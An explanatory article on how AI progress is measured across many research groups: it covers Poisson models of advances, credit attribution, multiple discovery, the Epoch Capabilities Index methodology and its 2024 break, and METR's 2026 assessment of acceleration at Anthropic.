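# Measuring AI Progress When Many Research Groups Contribute

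## What is counted, whose work is included, and against which clock

Measuring AI progress means estimating how quickly artificial intelligence systems gain abilities, or how quickly a given ability comes to take fewer resources to reach. Companies that train and sell large models, university laboratories, and small teams that publish methods for others to use all contribute to that progress. They work at different speeds, copy one another and report their results on different tests, and a single figure for the pace of the field has to combine their work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on trends in AI, gathered estimates of how fast better methods and data cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The combined error bars ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Much of that range comes from limited data, and most of the rest comes from analysts'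 decisions about how to interpret the data.

Suppose group A makes four advances a year, group B makes two and group C makes one. Saying that the field makes seven assumes that all advances count equally, that these groups are the whole field, that no two groups made the same advance, and that progress should be measured per calendar year. An analyst who drops one of these assumptions gets a different number from the same events.

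### Four choices

The unit to count is the *capability advance*, a measurable increase in what AI systems can do, or a method that reaches the same ability with fewer resources. To detect an increase, researchers mostly rely on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but a benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that dates from 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores therefore rose by roughly 14 points a year up to 2023 and 2 points a year afterwards. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating. The gains slowed because MMLU had reached *saturation*, the point at which models score so near a benchmark's ceiling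 that it no longer separates them.

METR, an evaluation organisation in Berkeley, California, uses a unit that isn't capped at 100%. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. GPT-2 could manage tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5, in August 2025, could manage tasks of about three hours. That is a ratio of 5,400, which no pair of MMLU scores could express. The estimates are less precise at the top of the scale. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR had too few harder ones to establish an upper limit.

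The *frontier* is the best result that any included group has reached by a given date, so it depends on which groups are included as well as on the research. It also depends on the test. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. Leaving OpenAI out would lower the overall frontier by two points but would not change the software-engineering frontier.

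Credit for a gain, or *attribution*, is harder to settle. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More of it generally yields a more capable model, but better methods and data also reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Analysts call this reduction over time *algorithmic progress*, although Epoch AI suspects that better data account for most of it. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A developer with ten times the compute and methods four times as efficient has forty times the effective compute. To split a past gain between training compute and efficiency, an analyst has to make an assumption about the groups. One earlier model assumed that every laboratory had software of the same quality at any given date. Its creator, who also wrote Epoch AI's guide, now calls that assumption clearly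 false and reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the model's estimate.

The last choice is the *clock*, the quantity against which the analyst counts advances. The usual clock is calendar time, which suits a government that wants to know when some capability will arrive. Another is *research effort*, the inputs to research, measured in researcher-years, spending or computing power for experiments. This is more useful to a company deciding whether to double its staff, because it can show how many advances the company gets per researcher-year.

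### How separate groups add up

The simplest model treats each group's advances as a Poisson process. Advances arrive at random moments and at a steady average rate, and the arrival of one does not change the chance of another. If the groups also work independently, their streams merge into a single Poisson process whose rate is the sum of theirs. The proof is short. Group A, at four advances a year, has a probability of e^(−4t) of producing nothing for t years. For B the probability is e^(−2t), and for C it is e^(−t). Independence permits multiplication, so the probability that all three produce nothing is

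e^(−4t) × e^(−2t) × e^(−t) = e^(−7t),

which is the formula for one group that makes seven advances a year. The average wait for the field's next advance is a seventh of a year, or 52 days. For someone who watches only A, it is 91 days. The next advance comes from A with probability 4/7, from B with probability 2/7 and from C with probability 1/7.

If advances arrive at random and average seven a year, the yearly count has a standard deviation of √7, about 2.6. The three groups would make four or fewer advances in roughly one year out of six, and ten or more about equally often. Comparing a year of four with a later year of ten would give an acceleration factor (the later rate divided by the earlier one) of 2.5, even though nothing about the research had changed. Adding a group to the list can have a similar effect even without random variation. If group D has made three advances a year all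 along but the analyst notices it only in the second year, the expected count rises from seven to ten.

The rates need not stay fixed. Write λ(t) for the field's combined rate at time t. The expected number of advances up to time T is the area under that rate:

N(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt.

If the rate of advances is proportional to effort, then λ(t) = k·E(t), where E(t) is the number of researchers at work and k is the number of advances per researcher-year. N(T) then equals k times the total researcher-years, regardless of when the work is done. Suppose A has 40 researchers, B has 20 and C has 10, and each advance takes ten researcher-years. If all three groups double their staff, the field goes from 7 to 14 advances a year, or one every 26 days. Progress is then twice as fast by the calendar but unchanged by the effort clock, because each researcher-year still yields 0.1 advances.

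Steady growth in staff sharpens the contrast. If the number of researchers started at 70 and doubled smoothly every year, the expected counts for the first three years would be about 10, 20 and 40. The counts would follow an exponential curve when plotted against the calendar but a straight line against cumulative researcher-years, unless each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

### One history, several speeds

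Few published figures are plain counts of advances. Some analysts count frontier records, which are results that beat every earlier one, and others fit a slope to an index. These measures can give different results from the same facts. Suppose research groups A, B and C all take one test, starting at 50, 40 and 30 points respectively. In the first year, A makes four advances worth 2 points each, B makes two worth 5 each, and C makes one worth 15. In the second year, A makes one advance worth 12 points in early January, B again makes two worth 5 each, and C makes four worth 2 each.

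| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Advances by all groups | 7 | 7 |
| Frontier records | 4 | 1 |
| Rise in the frontier score | 8 points | 12 points |
| Rise in the three groups' average score | 11 points | 10 points |

The pace of progress held steady when measured by the count of advances, fell by three quarters when measured by the count of records, and rose by half when measured by the slope of the frontier. The number of records depends on how many releases the leading group spreads its gains across. A could have set six records by releasing its 12 points as six models. The frontier slope excludes the work of B and C, although C's 15-point jump was the largest step any group made in either year. The count of advances gives that jump the same weight as each of C's later 2-point steps.

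Real advances differ in size by much more than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study discussed by Epoch AI, compared the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older kind of neural network for handling sequences, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At a training compute of 10^23 operations, the total efficiency gain was more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from the move from the LSTM to the Transformer and from a new balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other innovations in the comparison added very little. The exact shares are uncertain because they rest on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of compute, but counting each innovation equally would still give a badly wrong idea of where the gain came from.

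### Groups that learn from one another

AI research groups are not independent, although the Poisson sum requires them to be. The average is unaffected, because expected counts add up whether or not the groups are independent, as long as each advance is counted separately. But the spread around the average grows, because the groups all depend on much the same hardware, which makes their good and bad years coincide. If the supply of chips is equally likely to halve every group's rate or raise it by half in a given year, the expected number of advances that year is either 3.5 or 10.5. The average is still seven, but the standard deviation of the yearly count rises from 2.6 to 4.4, and a run of busy years becomes much weaker evidence that research itself has sped up.

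Published methods and departing staff also make it hard to divide credit among groups. Suppose that each of B's two yearly advances builds on a method that A published, or on know-how that a former employee of A brought along. The field still makes seven advances. Without A, it would lose six of them, A's own four and B's two. Without B it would lose two, and without C one. Those losses add up to nine, two more than the field made, because B's advances are counted twice. An analyst therefore cannot divide the credit by asking what would have happened without each group in turn.

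Epoch AI points out that if many groups can easily replicate an innovation, a second laboratory catches up shortly after the first one's breakthrough, and the gap between the two is weak evidence of who does the original work. Epoch AI has also asked whether Chinese companies and developers of open models can keep up with the frontier through talent and distillation.

Distillation is the most direct of these links. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which may belong to another group. In an early case, the company Hugging Face made DistilBERT from Google's BERT. By Epoch AI's account, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 3% of the training compute. On a chart of training compute, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But the student could not have existed without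 the teacher, and together they used about 103% of the original compute. The decision to include distilled models in a data set therefore affects how much of Google's work is credited to Hugging Face.

### One idea, two groups

Groups that have no contact can also arrive at the same idea. The sociologist Robert Merton studied such cases at length. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) started from a list of some 150 independent repeat discoveries and inventions, compiled by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas in 1922. Cases like these suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that Merton made a bolder claim in 1961, that all discoveries are in principle multiple and those made only once need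 explaining. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and others made them again.

A list of repeated discoveries doesn't show how common they are, and Merton conceded that the inevitability holds only under conditions nobody had properly identified. But if any of the seven advances are repeats, the field has gained fewer than seven ideas. If one of B's advances and C's only advance are ideas that A also found that year, the groups have made seven advances but the field has gained five ideas, one every 73 days.

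Merton rejected the argument that repeats like these two are waste, calling it "logically air-tight and sociologically false". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot tell how many attempts it took to make a solution likely. A small calculation supports Merton's view. Suppose three groups each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. In about 22% of such years, two or three succeed, and the slower ones look superfluous. A funder who then kept only one group would cut the chance of a solution from 66% to 30%. Each further group adds less than the last, and Merton wanted a way to find the point where another is no longer worth having, though he did not claim to have solved that problem.

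Repeats are also useful after the discovery because they help confirm the result and make other scientists more likely to notice it. Merton observed that a published finding often goes unnoticed until someone makes it again.

When two groups arrive at the same idea, a measure of what the field knows should count one advance, while a measure of how often research effort succeeds should count two. Neither count settles the credit, because each group would have found the idea without the other. Each group's contribution was to make the idea arrive sooner. If either group alone would have needed a year on average, and the Poisson model holds, the first of the two gets there after six months on average. The second group therefore shortened the expected wait by half a year, even if it finished last. Publication dates are a poor guide to such differences in timing. Merton described how rivalry makes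 scientists secretive early in an inquiry and hasty to publish later, and an outsider who works from release dates sees only the end of that process.

### The Median Group's list of insights

The Median Group, a small organisation that studies global catastrophic risks, made an early attempt to count AI ideas directly. Its 2018 timeline of the insights behind current AI reaches back to China's Han Dynasty, as *More Insight Timelines* notes. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* reproduces the group's definition of an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that allows better performance without more resources. This definition was meant to separate ideas from computing power.

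The group wanted the list for a forecast, and Epoch AI's review of forecasting models explains the method. The modellers took discoveries that they judged at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the record since 1945, which assumes a constant number of insights per year. They also needed a guess at how many insights human-level AI requires in total. Users could supply their own or adopt a Pareto distribution, under which very large totals remain fairly likely. If the field has found n insights and still lacks some, the probability that the total exceeds x is (n/x)^α, so a smaller α makes large totals more likely. With α equal to 1, there is a 50% chance that the total exceeds 2n and a 10% chance that it exceeds 10n.

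The model predicts late dates because it assumes a steady rate of progress and a long tail. In Epoch AI's summary, it gives a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030 and 15% by 2100, with a median beyond the year 3000. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five such models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% and their favourite 50%. In their review, they particularly question the steady rate, since insights may come more slowly once researchers have found the easy ones, or faster as investment grows.

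The line in turn depends on the list, and every entry on the list is a judgement. Somebody had to decide that a given discovery mattered as much as the LSTM, and where one insight stops and the next begins. A compiler could enter the Transformer once, for example, or as several component ideas. Hindsight is probably a worse problem. People recognise an idea as fundamental after others have built on it, so a list from 2018 is likely to be thin for the years just before, which would make an accelerating record look straight. *More Insight Timelines*, which called for a similar list for AI alignment, expected that it would need "judgment calls about relative importance". The straight-line fit gives equal weight to every insight that passes the threshold.

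The pace no longer looks constant when the unit is papers instead of insights. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) counted AI preprints, papers that researchers post before formal publication, on the online repository arXiv from 1993 to 2019. The yearly number grew about tenfold every six years, or 47% a year. Some of that growth must reflect the spreading habit of posting on arXiv, and a paper is a far smaller unit than an insight, but the two series overlap for a quarter of a century. The difference between them has two possible explanations. If papers roughly track research effort, each insight may now take far more work than it used to. Alternatively, the Median Group may have missed most of the recent insights.

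## The Epoch Capabilities Index: combining many benchmarks into one trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by Epoch AI, is based on test results, whereas the Median Group's compilers had to judge the importance of every insight on their list. The index covers any developer whose models have enough results. Because benchmarks saturate and developers report results on different ones, the ECI estimates every benchmark's difficulty and every model's capability together, on one scale.

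*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described the method and applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those ranked, paid for the study and supplied two of its five authors, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently. By mid-2026, the index used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

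### From test scores to a common scale

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the gap between capability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

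A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores level off near 100% for models well above that level and near 0% for models well below it. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones: ln(odds) = α_b(C_m − D_b). On a given benchmark, every extra point of capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor.

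The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around the 50% mark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points. The slopes differ because the mix of questions differs. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models sharply, but only near that level of difficulty. A test with more varied questions covers a wider range but has fewer questions at each level, which makes it noisier.

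A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores. It has no information about release dates, training compute or developers, so any trend over time has to come from the scores themselves. Two models with no test in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link their tests. In data that Epoch AI published on three mathematics tests, Llama 2-70B, a model from 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GPT-5 scored 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. These two models have no test in common, but GPT-4o mini connects them. It scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a mock competition paper on which GPT-5 scored 91%.

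Even a perfect fit does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix two numbers. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

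### An example with three models

Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, are released a year apart, and there are two tests, one easy and one hard. X takes only the easy test and scores 50%. Y scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Z takes only the hard test and scores 50%.

We first assume that the two tests have the same slope. X's odds on the easy test are 1 to 1 and Y's are 4 to 1, so Y is ahead of X by the amount of capability that multiplies the odds by four. We call this amount a step. Y's odds on the hard test are 1 to 4, so the test's difficulty is one step above Y. Z scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, one step above Y and two above X. If X and Z are the reference models, at 130 and 150, then a step is 10 points, Y is at 140, and progress was steady at 10 points a year.

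Without the assumption about the slopes, the fourfold difference in odds between Y and Z could correspond to different numbers of steps. It corresponds to two steps if the hard test has half the slope of the easy one, and to half a step if the hard test has double the slope.

| Slope of the hard test, relative to the easy one | Position of Y | Gain from X to Y | Gain from Y to Z | X's expected score on the hard test |
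|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 136.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 11% |
| Equal | 140 | 10 | 10 | 6% |
| Double | 143.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 1.5% |

The same four scores are consistent with the pace of progress having doubled, held steady or halved. Giving X the hard test could show which happened, because each case predicts a different score, shown in the last column. But the three predictions lie between 1.5% and 11%, where a few lucky guesses or faulty questions can change which one the result matches. Epoch AI therefore admits a model to the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them.

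Epoch AI used to look for the single best-fitting set of values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a version that gives a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark, which provides a better-founded measure of uncertainty. The new version can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. A score of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1, while a cut-off at 99% would mean odds of 99 to 1. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of cut-off affects the index.

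### The break in April 2024

To measure the pace of the field, Ho and colleagues kept only models that set a new frontier when they came out. A single straight line fitted to these models rises by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). When the researchers allowed the line to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, an acceleration factor of 1.95.

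Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on their scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. This difference of 0.84 units equals 20 ECI points, so the two slopes are about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. Epoch AI later put the acceleration at 90%. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions reports the corresponding rates as 8.2 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it.

The faster pace has lasted. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data* still put it at about 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 16 points more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier, or about 15 points a year. In October, Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the upward trend "continues unabated".

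The later slope is much better established than the earlier one. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, a width equal to more than two years of progress at the old pace. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has an interval only 7 points wide. The frontier also barely moved in the year before the break, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The figure of 8 points a year therefore depends heavily on where the fit places models older than GPT-4, which have the widest intervals.

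Epoch AI links the break to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The dates agree only roughly, since OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Epoch AI also estimates that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which is also later than the break.

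Leaving out one developer would probably not have changed the trend much, whichever companies contributed most to the break. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, scored within about 0.2 units of one another, or less than five months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

### Eight curves and four metrics

A line with one bend is only one way to describe a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes for the trend. Three use straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and all others. The other five are smooth curves, listed here from gentlest to steepest: a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

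The researchers fitted each shape to four metrics: the ECI, with data back to March 2022; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; a metric they built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks; and another they built from results on the second version of WeirdML.

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data more closely than a less flexible one, so the researchers judged the shapes by their predictions. They fitted each shape to the models released up to a cutoff date, used it to predict the scores of models released in the following six months, and recorded the error. Then they added one more model to the fitting data and repeated this until the data ran out. For the ECI, the first cutoff was in June 2024. To test the ranking, they removed single data points or blocks of days and checked whether a different shape ranked first.

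To guard against the effect of release schedules, they also ran the analysis on record-setting models only, on the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on the best score available each day. A fourth version drew a straight line between consecutive records so that frequent releases would not be mistaken for fast progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

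Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across these three metrics. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each metric, so the current growth rate is uncertain. Future growth is uncertain too, because the two straight lines imply a constant pace while a hyperbola implies continued acceleration.

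WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI's explanation is that developers have not focused recent training on the test's setting, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Alternatively, a real acceleration might not show up because the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

The three metrics that agree are not independent, because the mathematics index rests largely on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also among the benchmarks in the ECI. All three metrics lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The distinction between reasoning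 and other models also combines two changes. Within the same few months, developers began using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them, so the better fit of two lines doesn't identify which change mattered.

### How soon a new acceleration would show

The break described above is more than two years old. Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test how quickly the method would detect a new one. They generated artificial histories in which models suddenly began to improve faster while new benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate. They then produced scores from these histories, fitted the index to the scores, and looked for a point where the slope rose by more than a set factor.

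When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The share of models that accelerated had the second-largest effect. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did, though the quarter scenario is closer to what would happen if one or two developers pulled ahead.

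The method's weakness is false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled in pace, and that the method never misses a real doubling. Out of 100 such situations, it would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones (38% of 80), so an alarm would raise the analyst's estimate only from 20% to 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further and weighing it with other evidence.

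The 2024 break would not have triggered it, because the acceleration factor of 1.95 was just below the researchers' twofold threshold. The simulations also assume that the pace changes on a single date. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real accelerations may be more gradual and need other methods.

### What a point is worth

Saying that progress went from 8 points a year to 15 assumes that a point measures the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also acknowledges that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to ECI points.

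Benchmark scores cannot establish that the ECI scale is linear, because a different scale can fit them equally well. For example, we could replace every capability C with A = 2^(C/5), a number that doubles every five points, and every difficulty D with B = 2^(D/5). The gap C − D becomes 5·log₂(A/B), and a formula that uses this expression predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. The steps from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150 are equal on the ECI, but on the new scale the second is four times as large as the first. A trend that is a straight line on the ECI is therefore an exponential on the new scale. The even spacing of ECI points comes from the choice to model scores as a logistic function of C − D.

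METR's time horizon is a scale of almost this kind. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The same recent progress therefore looks like a steady climb in ECI points but like repeated doubling in hours of human work.

The sudden acceleration in 2024 would remain under any smooth rescaling of the ECI. Suppose that true capability is a smooth function f of the ECI score, C. Just before the break, true capability was rising by 8 × f′(C) a year, where f′(C) is the gain in capability per ECI point at that score. Just after the break, it was rising by 15 × f′(C) a year. Dividing the second rate by the first cancels f′(C), so capability growth sped up by a factor of about 1.9, whatever f is. This supports Epoch AI's position that relative changes in slope are meaningful even though the slopes themselves are not.

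The reply holds only if the change was sudden, because a suitable choice of scale can turn a gradual speed-up into a straight line. The comparison of eight curves could not rule out a gradual speed-up. The scale must also be smooth around April 2024, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 date from April 2024 or later, and many of these test programming, mathematics or work with software tools. The tests that measure frontier models therefore shifted from an older family to a newer one at about the time of the break. If the fit puts the slopes of the newer tests too low relative to the older ones, steady progress will appear to speed up where the two families meet, as in the first row of the table above. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with much longer ones, so its agreement with the ECI could come from a similar distortion where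 the two kinds of task meet, instead of confirming the acceleration.

The fit does, however, estimate its slopes from models that took both older and newer tests, and it predicts scores reasonably well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.81, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Their capability estimates also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Even so, a scale that predicts well can still be somewhat stretched in places.

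WeirdML is a single test, so it has no joins between benchmarks that could create a false break. Its straight line is what one would expect if the break were an artefact, but also if developers sped up only on the kinds of task they trained for. Distinguishing between these explanations would take a test that includes such tasks and covers models from well before 2024 to the present. Epoch AI says the shortage of benchmarks with that kind of range is the main limit on its analysis. There is good evidence that models began to improve faster on mathematics and programming tests in 2024, but much weaker evidence that AI capability in general began to grow almost twice as fast.

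### Different tests, different leaders

The choice of benchmarks also affects which developer appears to be ahead. Anyone who ranks models by a single capability number assumes that a model which is better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues looked for exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires a model to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two numbers capture most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to the ECI. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", and it reflects strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

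Epoch AI calculates separate indices for software engineering and mathematics to make such differences visible. *Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. A model must have results on at least two of those benchmarks. A mathematics score of 160 beside a general score of 155 means that the model does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so for that domain Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks and fitted the scale again.

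Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applied these indices to Anthropic's models. In most generations, Claude scored higher in software engineering than its general ECI would suggest, and lower in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. Anthropic would have placed higher throughout on an index with more programming tests, and lower on one with more mathematics.

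By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, but Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in software engineering. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. The statistics don't determine how much each subject should count towards the overall score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same.

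The selection of results can also favour some developers. Companies may publish only their better scores, which Epoch AI tries to offset by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Companies can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far these models are behind the frontier. A model's score can also change without any new results for that model, because Epoch AI fits all the data together each time it calculates the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.3 in one version of Epoch AI's data and 146.8 in another.

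*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four and adds human groups to the scale as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. On the axis for fluid intelligence, AI models have probably passed average humans but not yet the experts. However, more axes bring more uncertainty. Four of the ten runs of the model settled on a different solution, which placed the human groups at different points on the scale and moved the projected dates for overtaking the experts by months or years.

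Epoch AI's own domain indices cannot show which subject has advanced faster, because Epoch AI scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering can be used to compare it with other models, but they do not mean that AI has progressed further in mathematics than in programming.

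## Anthropic's speed-up in 2026: one company's trend and the whole field's

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably because Anthropic was using its own AI to do research. This was the second apparent doubling in about two years, after the ECI's break in April 2024. The earlier break was in the progress of the frontier, to which any developer could contribute, whereas METR's estimate covered only Anthropic and was based partly on unreleased models. The estimate doesn't establish whether the field has also sped up again, because a company can double its own pace while the frontier hardly changes.

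### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal records from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The work occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the efficiency of training methods over the years, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output and staff surveys, according to a summary reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It did not try the unreleased models and, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, did not ask to.

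METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

In exchange for giving METR access, Anthropic could delete any non-public information before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the deletions: estimates of how much training had sped up, how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it splits its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

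Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the deletions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the deleted details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

The published case therefore rests mainly on benchmark scores. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the deleted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't tell how much that evidence should change their views, or even in which direction.

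### An estimate between 1.1 and 2.9

The benchmark scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models. METR compared Anthropic's AECI trend before and after October 2025, and its main analysis found that the later trend was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

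METR based its overall judgement on more than this graph. Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include in the fit. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

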